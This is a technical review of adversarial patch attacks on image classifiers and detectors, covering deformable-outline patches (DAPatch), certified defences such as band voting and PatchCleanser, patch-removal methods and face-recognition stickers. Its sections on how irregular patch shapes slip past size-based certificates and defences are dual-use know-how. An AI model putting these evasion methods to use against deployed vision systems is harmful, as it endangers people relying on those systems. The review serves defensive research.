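Chen and colleagues tested whether a white patch might succeed simply by covering a part of the object that the classifier needs. They used the patch's convex hull, which covers every pixel that the patch covers and also the gaps between its spikes. If covering the object were enough, the hull should work at least as well as the patch. At the 3% limit, the hull fooled ResNet-152 on only 5.0% of the images, although its average area was more than twice that of the patch.

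The hull performed much like other plain shapes of its size. A white circle with an area of nearly 5% scored 4.6% on the same network. Filling in the dents therefore removed almost all of the advantage, so the advantage must depend on the pattern that the white spikes and the remaining strips of photograph form along the edge.

That pattern may be fine enough to act as a texture. With 36 rays, neighbouring rays are 10 degrees apart, so their ends are only about four pixels apart at 25 pixels from the centre. If long and short rays alternate, they form white stripes a few pixels wide with strips of the photograph between them. A classifier whose early layers respond to small patterns may treat this much like a two-coloured texture. The experiment removes the colours inside the patch, but it cannot fully separate shape from texture at this scale.

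The hull test also leaves the comparison partly unfair. The algorithm used the classifier's gradients to fit the outline to each image, whereas the circle and the square were fixed. The hull was derived from an optimised outline but was not itself optimised. Part of the gap between 23.6% and 3.3% therefore comes from fitting the patch to the image, and a simple shape might gain just as much if the attacker could choose its position and proportions.

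Yang and colleagues had already shown how large that benefit can be. Their attack placed three plain grey rectangles on an image. A program trained by reinforcement learning picked two opposite corners for each rectangle, and was rewarded for successful choices and penalised for the area covered. This score-based attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. It reduced the accuracy of MobileNet v2 to zero while covering an average of 5.35% of the image, or 4.11% if the program could also choose the colours. In the experiment of Chen and colleagues, a white circle covering 4.98% of the image fooled the same type of network on 10.2% of the images, and the optimised outline, covering 4.34%, fooled it on 35.7%.

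The two experiments are not directly comparable because Yang and colleagues used three patches instead of one, let the area vary freely between images, and attacked a classifier that mislabelled 31.2% of the images before the attack. Even so, rectangles in well-chosen places can evidently cause more errors than a patch with an elaborate outline at a random position.

Chen and colleagues did not report two useful controls. The first would optimise a simple shape, such as an ellipse, under the same conditions, to measure how much the outline's detail contributes. The second would paste each optimised outline into a different photograph. If the outline still fooled the classifier, its shape would have a general effect. Otherwise, its success would depend on how it fits the original image.

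### Outline and texture combined

Optimising the outline helps much less once the patch has a texture, and it helps small patches most. The next table compares DAPatch on ResNet-152 with the best fixed outline at each limit. The last column shows how large a circular GAP patch would have to be to match DAPatch, estimated by linear interpolation between the areas that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Area limit | Best fixed outline | DAPatch | Gain in points | Average area of DAPatch | Estimated area of an equally successful circle |
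|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 44.8% | 52.2% | 7.4 | 0.41% | 0.64% |
| 1% | 74.4% | 78.8% | 4.4 | 0.85% | 1.30% |
| 2% | 91.3% | 93.1% | 1.8 | 1.70% | 2.30% |
| 3% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 0.1 | 2.62% | 3.12% |

DAPatch's lead shrinks from 7.4 percentage points at the 0.5% limit to 0.1 at 3%, or one image out of 1,000. One reason is that the best fixed outline at the 3% limit failed on only 22 images, so no other outline could have beaten it by more than 2.2 points.

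Comparing estimated areas avoids this ceiling. To match DAPatch's success rate, a circle would need roughly 55% more area at the two smallest limits and about 20% more at the 3% limit. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, because they assume that success rises linearly with patch area, whereas the increase slows as patches grow.

Chen and colleagues averaged the areas of the deformable patches over successful attacks only, so these averages also require caution. This makes no difference for a fixed circle, but the area of a deformable patch varies between images. At the 0.5% limit, the average of 0.41% omits the 478 patches that failed. In the white-patch test at the 3% limit, the average for the optimised outline omits 764 patches, and the average for the hull covers only the roughly 50 images on which it succeeded.

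Individual patches can also exceed the area limit, since only a penalty in the loss enforces it. On EfficientNet-b7, even the average area was slightly too large, at 2.003% under the 2% limit and 3.014% under the 3% limit. The published averages understate the area DAPatch used if failed patches tended to be larger than successful ones, and overstate it if they tended to be smaller.

The benefit of the outline varied greatly between networks. The success rates below are percentages for the 0.5% limit. The second column gives results for the circular GAP patch, which uses the same loss as DAPatch.

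| Network | Circle with the same loss | Best fixed outline | DAPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 52.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| MobileNet v2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 65.8 |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 45.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| Swin-B | 34.4 | 37.2 | 39.7 |

With the loss held constant, the optimised outline added between 3.2 points (EfficientNet-b7) and 11.3 points (ViT-B/16). Of the 2022 experiments, this comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of shape alone in a textured patch, though some of the gain may come from tuning the sharpness of the mask's edge.

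Changing the loss can matter as much as optimising the outline. On VGG-19, the best patch with a fixed outline was a circle with LaVAN's loss, which scored 6.1 points more than a circle with GAP's loss. DAPatch, which optimises the outline, scored 6.2 points more than the GAP circle. Chen and colleagues did not report results for an optimised outline with LaVAN's loss, so it is unclear whether an attacker could combine the two gains.

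With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of at most about 2.2 points if both attacks succeed on broadly the same images. The gains on ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The leads over the best fixed outline on VGG-19, EfficientNet-b7 and Swin-B are too small to be sure of.

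### Traffic signs and targeted attacks

On traffic signs, the patch's outline made hardly any difference. At the smallest area limit, 0.5%, DAPatch fooled ResNet-152 on 15.0% of the signs, and the best fixed outline did so on 14.8%. These low success rates left room for a larger difference, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the result. Across three networks and five area limits, DAPatch's lead never exceeded 1.8 percentage points. Its large gains with small patches may therefore be specific to ImageNet photographs.

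Even these small leads are doubtful. In a single run on 500 images, every success rate must be a multiple of 0.2%. All the GAP and LaVAN rates are, but ten of DAPatch's fifteen are not. A rate of 27.1%, for example, would correspond to 135.5 images. DAPatch's figures may be averages of two runs or come from a different number of images. A minor difference in procedure could account for leads this small.

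The targeted attacks on ImageNet required larger patches, and the benefit of deforming the outline also appeared at larger areas. On ResNet-152, DAPatch led the best fixed outline by 0.2 points at the 1% limit, 2.5 at 3%, 4.3 at 5% and 0.2 at 10%. Deforming the outline helped most on this network at intermediate sizes, where it could change whether an attack succeeded. At the 1% limit more than 90% of the attacks failed, and at 10% nearly all the best ones succeeded.

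The loss had a much larger effect here. At the 3% limit, a circular patch produced the target label on 44.3% of the images with GAP's loss and on 23.9% with LaVAN's. That 20.4-point difference is about eight times DAPatch's lead over its best rival.

### Shape-biased classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. They trained networks on altered ImageNet photographs in which the objects kept their shapes but received random textures. One of these networks, ResNet50-SIN, was trained only on such images, so it had to depend mainly on shape. Chen and colleagues argued that a shape-biased network would be more vulnerable to an optimised outline. They considered the best potential defence to be "debiased" networks, which other researchers had trained to use both shape and texture.

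The paper's evidence is the increase in each network's error rate at the 0.5% limit. DAPatch raised the error rate of ResNet50-SIN from 20.3% to 74.1%, or 53.8 points (the paper gives 54.8, which does not match its table), and that of the debiased ResNet-50 from 2.3% to 46.6%, or 44.3 points. But this comparison does not separate vulnerability to shape from vulnerability to patches in general, so the results for fixed outlines are also needed.

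| Network | Error before the attack | Best fixed outline | DAPatch | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-SIN | 20.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% | 3.7 |
| ResNet50-SIN+IN | 3.5% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 3.4 |
| ResNet50-SIN+IN-IN | 2.1% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-Debiased | 2.3% | 44.0% | 46.6% | 2.6 |
| ResNet152-Debiased | 2.1% | 34.1% | 37.4% | 3.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 44.8% | 52.2% | 7.4 |

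The best fixed outline raised the error rate by 50.1 points on the shape-biased ResNet50-SIN and by 41.7 on the debiased ResNet-50, a gap of 8.4 points. With DAPatch, which optimises the outline, the gap was 9.5 points. Optimising the outline therefore accounts for only 1.1 points of the gap, and most of the rest reflects ResNet50-SIN's greater weakness to patches of any kind.

ResNet50-SIN also labelled fewer images correctly to begin with. As a share of the images each network originally labelled correctly, the gains from the outline are about 4.6% on ResNet50-SIN and 2.7% on the debiased network, which is still a modest difference.

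ResNet50-SIN was trained only on altered photographs, which may explain its general weakness. It mislabelled a fifth of the test images before the attack, far more than the other networks. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet50-SIN+IN on both altered and ordinary photographs, and gave ResNet50-SIN+IN-IN further training on ordinary ones. Both networks had much lower error rates than ResNet50-SIN, with or without a patch.

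The gains on these three networks fall from 3.7 to 3.4 to 0.0 points as ordinary photographs play a larger part in the training, which fits the claim about shape bias. At the 1% limit, however, the gains are 1.8, 3.2 and 1.5 points, so the order does not hold. The ordinary ResNet-152 also fits the claim poorly, because its gain of 7.4 points is twice that of the most shape-biased network. But it is deeper, and Chen and colleagues did not include an ordinary ResNet-50, which would have been the natural control.

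ResNet-152 allows a comparison between ordinary and debiased training. DAPatch succeeded on 52.2% of the images with the ordinary version and 37.4% with the debiased one, and the gain from deforming the outline fell from 7.4 points to 3.3. This supports the idea that a classifier that uses both shape and texture is harder to attack. But the success rate of patches with fixed outlines also fell, from 44.8% to 34.1%, so again most of the drop in DAPatch's success rate has little to do with shape.

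A plain white patch would have been a more direct test, because it has no texture for a shape-biased network to ignore. Chen and colleagues reported white-patch results only for ordinary classifiers.

Yang and colleagues had tested the opposite prediction in 2020, that a classifier which relies on shape should resist a textured patch. They built a library of 30 textures for each ImageNet class and cut square patches from it. Their program chose the textures and positions, and in one version could add up to four squares, each covering 4% of the image. These squares reduced the accuracy of a shape-biased network from 73.7% to 0.5% and that of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 72.8% to 0.3%. The attack covered almost the same average area of the image on both networks, 5.19% and 5.06% respectively, and needed 1,242 and 1,137 queries. Relying on shape gave the network no visible protection against textured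 patches, just as it had little to do with how much an attack gained from an optimised outline.

### Later tests

Little independent evidence has appeared since 2022, and it comes from tests on the same generation of classifiers, none newer than the Swin transformer of 2021. Yong and colleagues tested only object detectors.

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested the deformable attack on quantised image classifiers, which store their numbers with fewer bits so that they can run on phones and other small devices. They computed patches on a ResNet-34 with the usual 32 bits and tried them on quantised versions of the same network. The deformable patch succeeded on 83.46% of the images at 32 bits, 59.32% at 8 bits, 55.82% at 4 bits and 49.87% at 2 bits.

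These results show that the attack works on a network its inventors had not tested, but they do not measure how much the outline contributes. On the same ResNet-34, LaVAN scored 97% to 99% at 32 bits and 50% to 56% at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues list LaVAN's sizes as "noise percentages" of 0.06 to 0.1, apparently 6% to 10% of the image, but give no size for the deformable patch, so LaVAN's higher rates may come from larger patches.

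In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, coloured rectangles produced the chosen label on only 25.9% of the images, while covering 18.45% of the image on average. Textured squares reached 97.6% while covering 7.80%. Yang and colleagues reasoned that plain patches are weak in targeted attacks because they can remove information from an image but cannot add any. Wang and colleagues studied outlines without any texture, and their results qualify this explanation.

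A classifier can recognise an object from some outlines alone, though perhaps not from a rectangle. Wang and colleagues optimised plain silhouettes on a black background for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and seven classifiers. When they used frequencies above K = 20, most of the classifiers gave the chosen label to more than 96% of the silhouettes, and Swin to about 90%. The silhouette for tench, a freshwater fish, looks like a fish to people as well. However, each silhouette was the only object in the image and had no area limit, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well small patches would work on photographs.

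In other examples, Wang and colleagues used an optimised outline to hide part of a photograph. Covering the teeth and dorsal fin of a great white shark, 26.17% of the image, changed the label to "hammerhead". Covering the face of a boxer dog, 11.49% of the image, changed it to "basenji". Covering the right part of an object can therefore change the label, but in these two examples it took far more area than the white patches of 2022, which were placed at random and whose hulls covered less than 6% of the image at the 3% limit.

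*IAP* compared two fixed patch shapes, a square and a circle, with Swin-Base as the target. A square 84 pixels wide, covering 14% of the image, produced the label "toaster" on 99.4% of the photographs. A circle 84 pixels across covered 11% and succeeded on 99.2%. Shape evidently matters little between these two patches at this size, but because both rates are close to 100%, it could still matter for smaller patches. A square covering 2% of the image succeeded on only 72.2% of the photographs, so comparing it with a circle of the same area would have been a better test.

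## Defences against patches of unknown shape

A failed attack on a defence proves little, because a better one may succeed. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* with local gradient smoothing, which suppresses parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do inside an adversarial texture. With patches of 42×42 pixels, a defended ImageNet classifier was 78% accurate against an attack that ignored the smoothing. When the attack also computed its gradients through the smoothing step, accuracy fell to 14%. The same change to the attack reduced accuracy from 56% to 13% for digital watermarking, which masks regions where the loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels.

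A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within a stated size can change the output. Its certified accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly and for which the proof holds. The accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between this figure and the accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far. For deformable patches, which attacks the guarantee covers depends largely on the definition of size used in the proof.

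### Voting on narrow bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, based their proof on a vote. Their classifier receives one vertical band of the image at a time, s pixels wide, with a special "no data" value in place of every other pixel, and votes for a class. It votes once for a band starting at each column. Bands that run over the right edge continue on the left, so an image w pixels wide produces w bands. The class with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the class with the lower index.

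A patch can change a band's vote only if it touches that band. On a 32-pixel-wide image with bands of width 4, a patch 5 pixels wide that starts at column 11 touches the eight bands that start at columns 8 to 15. In general, a patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 bands of width s.

In the worst case, every touched band takes a vote away from the winner and gives one to the same rival, so each band reduces the lead by two. Writing n_c for the winner's votes and n_c′ for a rival's, the winner c is safe if, for every rival c′,

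n_c ≥ n_c′ + 2(m + s − 1),

with one extra vote required if a tie would go to the rival. In the example, the winner needs a lead of 16 or 17 votes. The proof holds for any texture and any position of the patch, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

With these settings, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10's 32×32 images against 5×5 patches, and the classifier's accuracy without an attack was 83.8%. On ImageNet, with bands 25 pixels wide and patches of 42×42 pixels, they certified 13.9% of the images, and accuracy without an attack was 44.6%. The later *Smoothed ViT*, which combines the vote with a vision transformer, significantly raised certified accuracy without a substantial loss of ordinary accuracy, according to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023).

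The voting does not depend on the patch's width. The winning class's lead determines the widest patch that the image can provably withstand. With s = 25, for example, a lead of 130 votes is enough for a patch 41 pixels wide, since 2 × (41 + 24) = 130. Levine and Feizi found that the best band width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained model can be used for many patch sizes.

### Why pixel area is the wrong measure

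The theorem is about squares of m×m pixels, but it also covers any patch that fits inside one. A spiky patch can need a much larger square than its area suggests. Chen and colleagues show a deformable patch that covers 2.090% of the image, while its convex hull covers 6.178%. On a 224×224 image, these areas are about 1,049 and 3,100 pixels.

A square with the same area as the patch would have a side of about 32.4 pixels, or 33 when rounded up. But any square that contains the patch must also contain its hull, so it needs a side of at least 56 pixels. A side of 56 is enough only if the hull is itself an upright square. A round hull of the same area would be 63 pixels wide.

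The table shows the results of applying the vote condition to these widths with s = 25. The last column is for the case where each of the 224 bands votes for one class, all votes against the winner go to a single rival, and the winner would win a tie.

| Assumed shape | Width m | Bands touched | Lead required | Votes required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with the patch's own area | 33 | 57 | 114 | 169 |
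| Smallest possible enclosing square | 56 | 80 | 160 | 192 |
| Round hull | 63 | 87 | 174 | 199 |

Suppose the correct class wins by 170 votes to 54. The lead of 116 is enough to prove that no 33×33 patch can change the result, but not enough to prove the same for the spiky patch, even though both cover about 2% of the image. A defender who converted the area limit into a square would therefore issue a certificate that does not hold for the spiky patch. Despite the gaps between its spikes, that patch touches exactly the same bands as its hull, because a patch in one piece has at least one pixel in every column between its left and right ends.

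The proof for vertical bands uses only the patch's width, so the area of the hull is also the wrong measure. An upright strip 10 pixels wide and 105 tall touches 34 bands. On its side, the strip touches 129 and would require a lead of 258 votes, more than the 224 available. A horizontal line one pixel thick across the whole image covers only 0.45% of it and touches every vertical band. Horizontal bands would solve that problem, but a thin cross that spans the image in both directions defeats both versions of the proof with 0.89% of the pixels. Such a cross might not fool the classifier, but the vote cannot rule it out.

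A defender can avoid assumptions about shape by counting pixels instead. Levine and Feizi had earlier proposed a classifier that votes on sets of k randomly chosen pixels rather than on bands. If the attacker controls a share a of the image, the chance that a set contains at least one altered pixel is approximately

Δ = 1 − (1 − a)^k,

wherever the altered pixels lie. The guarantee requires the winner's share of the votes to exceed 0.5 + Δ, so Δ must be below 0.5. For a patch area of 2%, this limits k to 34 pixels, whereas a band 25 pixels wide contains 5,600. Hardly any photograph is recognisable from 34 scattered pixels. The approach is more practical for very small attacks. On CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 45.0% for this method against any 10 altered pixels, about 1% of the image.

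### Certificates for other shapes

Chiang and colleagues used a different kind of proof, interval bound propagation. A pixel under the patch could have any value from 0 to 1, so the method assigns it that whole interval, while the other pixels keep their single values. It then works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit could reach. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a is a patch pixel and b is a pixel outside the patch with the value 0.5, the result must lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The image is safe if the correct class scores at least as high as every other class even in the worst case. The method repeats the calculation for every possible position of the patch.

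This method can use the patch's exact outline instead of an enclosing square. Chiang and colleagues trained networks to withstand square patches, then computed new certificates for other shapes with the same number of pixels (slightly more for some rectangles). The table shows certified accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Pixels in patch | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
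|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 91.6 | – | 92.5 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| MNIST | 16 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 46.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
| MNIST | 25 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50.8 | – | 46.1 | 48.6 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 36.9 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.7 |

Chiang and colleagues call the transfer surprisingly good and put the loss at no more than 5% in most cases on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10. This is fair for compact shapes, but the losses on MNIST were 22.7 points for lines of 16 pixels and 27.3 points for lines of 25 pixels. The loss for one rectangle on CIFAR-10 was also higher, at 7.9 points.

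An enclosing square can greatly overstate the area of a line-shaped patch. A line of 25 pixels needs a 25×25 square, which would cover 80% of a 28×28 MNIST image and leave almost nothing to classify. The interval method used the line's exact shape instead and certified 32.4% of the images. But the defender had to specify the shape in advance, and a certificate for a line gives no protection against a spiky patch with the same number of pixels. The method also has trouble with large images, and Chiang and colleagues thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

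A later method has been applied to an irregular patch, but it gives a weaker guarantee. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) tested a jagged triangle on a stop sign, meant to resemble a beam of sunlight, so the patch could only brighten pixels. The program looks for a region of inputs that provably produce the required output, and stops when this region covers 90% of the possible inputs. That is useful for natural sunlight, but an attacker would search the remaining 10% for an input that causes an error.

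### Masks large enough for the patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), another certified defence, covers the patch with a mask. It places the mask at many positions on the image, one at a time, and classifies each masked version. The mask size and positions guarantee that at least one mask hides the whole patch. If all versions receive the same label, the defence returns that label.

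If the labels disagree, the defence takes each version with a minority label and applies every mask a second time. If the first mask hid the patch, the version contains no adversarial pixels, so its label should stay the same under every second mask. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and usually restore the correct label, so the label changes. The defence returns a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority label. The result is guaranteed to be correct when the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks.

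On ImageNet, the defence achieved an accuracy of 83.9% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square covering 2% of the image, far better than the early voting results. Unlike the vote, it requires the defender to estimate the patch's size before classifying anything. A mask for a 33×33 patch must hide at least 2.2% of a 224×224 image. A square mask must cover at least 6.25% to hide the spiky patch, so two such masks can remove 12.5% of the image. Larger masks are more likely to hide the object itself, which lowers the certified accuracy. If the defender prepares for the 33×33 square and the attacker uses the spiky patch, no mask is large enough and the proof does not apply.

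Xiang and colleagues also consider an attacker who may use any rectangle of a given area. The patch no longer has to be square, but the rectangle enclosing a deformable patch can be several times the patch's own area, so the defender still needs a limit on the patch's extent. More recent work has not removed this requirement. *CertMask* (2025), which reduces the computation needed for certification by choosing masks more efficiently, leaves patches of unknown size to future research. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises the band method for relying on assumptions about size and placement that may fail in medical images, where artefacts can be irregular or spread over several regions.

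### The deformable patch against defended classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested DAPatch against four defences, with patches covering about 2% of the image. The defences were gradient smoothing, watermarking, derandomised smoothing and PatchGuard. PatchGuard is a certified defence whose network computes each feature from a small window of the image, so a patch can corrupt only the features whose windows it touches. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each classifier mislabelled.

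| Defence | Network | No attack | Best fixed outline | DAPatch | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-152 | 0 | 91.3 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| None | ViT-B/16 | 0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 1.5 |
| Gradient smoothing | ResNet-152 | 3.7 | 51.4 | 53.9 | 2.5 |
| Gradient smoothing | ViT-B/16 | 3.0 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 0.6 |
| Watermarking | ResNet-152 | 10.2 | 69.4 | 69.5 | 0.1 |
| Watermarking | ViT-B/16 | 10.3 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 0.3 |
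| PatchGuard | BagNet-17 | 24.8 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| Derandomised smoothing | ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 0.1 |

DAPatch has the highest error rate in every row, but under derandomised smoothing it leads by only one image. That defence has a 7.8% error rate without an attack, which accounts for most of the errors. DAPatch adds 5.6 points and the best fixed outline adds 5.5. Under PatchGuard, DAPatch adds 7.9 points and the best fixed outline adds 6.5. This difference of 14 images may be real, but with error rates near 32% on 1,000 images it could also be chance.

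The small gains on the undefended networks are partly a ceiling effect. The certified defences left plenty of room for improvement, so a ceiling effect does not explain why DAPatch's advantage nearly disappears against them.

Few images may have had a close vote. Five of the six attacks on derandomised smoothing produced error rates between 12.9% and 13.4%, as would be expected if almost any patch could change the result for those few images and none of these patches could change it for the rest.

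When a patch's area is limited, spreading it out also leaves fewer patch pixels in each band. A round patch of 1,049 pixels is about 37 pixels wide and touches 61 bands, with an average of 430 patch pixels in each. A spiky patch with the same area and a width of 63 pixels touches 87 bands, but averages only about 300 patch pixels in each. It can therefore influence more votes, but has fewer pixels with which to change each one. The proof does not account for this trade-off because it assumes that touching a band is enough to control its vote.

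The attack may also have been too weak. A vote is either 0 or 1, so it has the same flat gradient as a hard mask. Levine and Feizi therefore attacked a substitute that used smooth scores instead of votes, with 80 random starts of 150 steps each for every image. Chen and colleagues used 100 steps and say only that they attacked the network as modified by the defence. If the gradient with respect to the ray lengths was zero or uninformative, the outline would have stayed close to its starting circle. The average area of 2.001% fits this suspicion, since the circle's area was 2.010%, whereas on the undefended ResNet-152 the average had shrunk to 1.70%. This is weak evidence, however, because the average includes only successful attacks, and the number of images the classifier mislabelled before any attack was more than half the number of successful attacks.

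The proof leaves room for stronger attacks. For 30.7% of the images in Levine and Feizi's ImageNet experiment, the classifier gave the correct label but could not certify it against a 42×42 patch. The 2022 patches added errors on only 5.6% of the images they were tested on. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the patch sizes and models differ, but with so many images uncertified, the proof cannot show that a patch's shape is irrelevant.

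The 7.8% error without an attack is also puzzling, since Levine and Feizi reported an accuracy of 44.6%, or an error of 55.4%. Chen and colleagues used easier test images, which their undefended networks had all labelled correctly. But even if all the defended classifier's correct answers fell within this selection, the selection could contain no more than 48% of ImageNet's photographs, a low share for networks that usually label most photographs correctly. A wider band might explain the discrepancy, because it gives the classifier more of the image to work with. It would also let the patch touch more bands, which would weaken the certificate. The paper does not give the band width, so readers cannot tell from it which images the vote had certified.

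The 2022 results probably understate how vulnerable gradient smoothing is. DAPatch left the defended ResNet-152 with an accuracy of 46.1%, compared with 14% in the experiment of Chiang and colleagues, who attacked a different network and let the attacker choose among the image's corners. DAPatch was placed at random. Smoothing does not rely on the patch having a particular outline, but it does rely on the inside being noisy. A plain white patch has sharp changes only along its edge, so the defence should leave most of it intact. Chen and colleagues did not test their white patches on a defended classifier. Such a test would have shown how much the defence depends on texture.

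### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images so that it learns to label them correctly. Chen and colleagues tested four such networks. Fast-AT was trained on images with faint noise of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. The other three came from a project on feature denoising, which adds filters inside the network, though only two of them had the filters. All four defences target whole-image perturbations, so the experiment tests whether resistance to faint noise also helps against patches.

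The table gives percentages at the 0.5% area limit, with the ordinary ResNet-152 for comparison.

| Network | No attack | Best fixed outline | DAPatch | Errors added by DAPatch | Gain from the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 0 | 44.8 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 7.4 |
| Fast-AT | 33.4 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 17.9 | 0.7 |
| Adv-ResNet-152 | 36.8 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-152-Denoise | 30.1 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 32.2 | 0.6 |
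| ResNeXt-101-Denoise | 20.5 | 51.2 | 52.9 | 32.4 | 1.7 |

Adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to faint noise, also gives some protection against small patches, but it considerably lowers accuracy on unpatched images. Of the images each network labelled correctly without a patch, DAPatch fooled between 27% and 46% with adversarial training and 52% without it. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 has a higher raw rate than the ordinary version, at 62.5% against 52.2%, but it mislabelled 36.8% of the images without any patch, so DAPatch added only 25.7 points.

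The gain from the outline shrinks much more, from 7.4 points to between 0.6 and 1.7, possibly because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine patterns, including the narrow stripes along the edge of a spiky patch. Chen and colleagues' claim that DAPatch always does better on these networks is slightly too strong. At the 1% limit, a circle fooled ResNeXt-101-Denoise on 70.5% of the images and DAPatch on 68.9%, though the circle was about a tenth larger. At the 5% limit, Chen and colleagues report that the two attacks tied on the same network, at 95.7%.

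Training on patches instead of faint noise would be a more direct defence, but *IPG* (2025) warns that a network trained on patches with particular shapes and positions may resist only similar patches.

### Finding and removing irregular patches

Many recent defences try to find the patch and remove it before the image reaches the main model. Most were designed for object detectors. None of the tests below proves that a defence is robust.

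Segment and Complete uses a network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, then extends the marked area to a complete shape. The marking step can in principle follow any outline, although it depends on the training examples. The completion step is more sensitive to shape, since it could leave part of a patch exposed if the outline differs from the one it was designed for. *PAD* (2024), a removal method that needs no examples of patches, reduced the attack success rate to 2.27% on photographs of printed patches of various shapes and sizes. Segment and Complete brought the rate 0.1 points lower, but its network had been trained on the same collection with accurate masks, and it also covered many areas outside the patches.

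In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences on 94 types of patch, including circles, squares, rectangles and natural outlines such as dogs. They mainly measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. The mean score across all patches was 30.7 without a defence, 60.9 with Segment and Complete, 71.6 with gradient smoothing and 76.1 with *PAD*, although *PAD* needed around 30 seconds per image. These means combine all the outlines, so they do not show which defences work well against irregular ones.

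Zheng and colleagues also found that the method that located patches most accurately was not the one that best protected the detector. This matters for spiky patches because a mask that misses the tips may still remove enough of the pattern to stop the attack, while a mask with a neat outline may leave the damaging part visible.

Some papers claim that their defences handle unfamiliar shapes, but the evidence varies. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) lets the attacker place the patch anywhere and doesn't require the defender to know its size, provided that the patch is much smaller than the image. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) compares parts of an image with a database of square, round, triangular and realistic patches. It argues that irregular patches can still be detected if their similarity to the stored examples exceeds a threshold, but whether a patch with an optimised outline would exceed it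 still needs testing.

*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tested a defence that gathers several views of a scene before deciding. The defence was trained on rectangular patches, then tested on other shapes covering the same 4% of the image. It protected an object detector better than rival methods. Keeping the area constant makes this a useful test of shape, though the researchers chose the outlines themselves and optimised only the textures.

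The closest test to a deformable attack involved thermal cameras. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) trained a detector on images with randomly simulated patches, so that it learned to find both people and patches. The detector had higher average precision than an undefended model against an attack that optimises the patch's shape and position for each image, so training on random shapes can help against optimised ones. A harder test would optimise the outline against the defended detector, since Zheng and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a defence can substantially bypass existing methods.

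## Digital experiments on face recognition models

An attacker has less room to place a patch on a face than in most photographs of objects. Face recognition systems often include a liveness check, which looks for blinking, mouth movements, depth or skin texture to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. A patch over the eyes or mouth could interfere with this check. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) therefore located 81 landmarks on each face and allowed patches only on skin, such as the cheeks and forehead. Xie and colleagues used the same method to choose where their infrared-absorbing ink could go. In the digital experiments, the researchers added the patches to image files rather than to real faces.

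The position of the patch matters more on a face than on an ordinary photograph. The system aligns every face to a standard pose, so a given pixel shows roughly the same part of the face in every picture, and the patch's position determines which features it changes. Wei, Guo and Yu tried one sticker at every permitted position on 2,000 photographs of faces against the FaceNet recognition model. On about 97% of the faces that the sticker could disguise, the successful positions formed clusters, and on about 60% they formed a single cluster. The clusters' locations varied from person to person. The area between the eyebrows accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks and the chin for slightly more than a tenth, with the rest spread fairly evenly over the forehead and cheeks.

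Success also has a different meaning in face recognition, because the system compares vectors. In identification, a dodging attack succeeds when anyone else in the database is a closer match than the correct person, so a larger database gives it more chances. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Deep-Learning-Based Face Recognition Systems Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Hwang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that their attack succeeded more often when the database contained more people.

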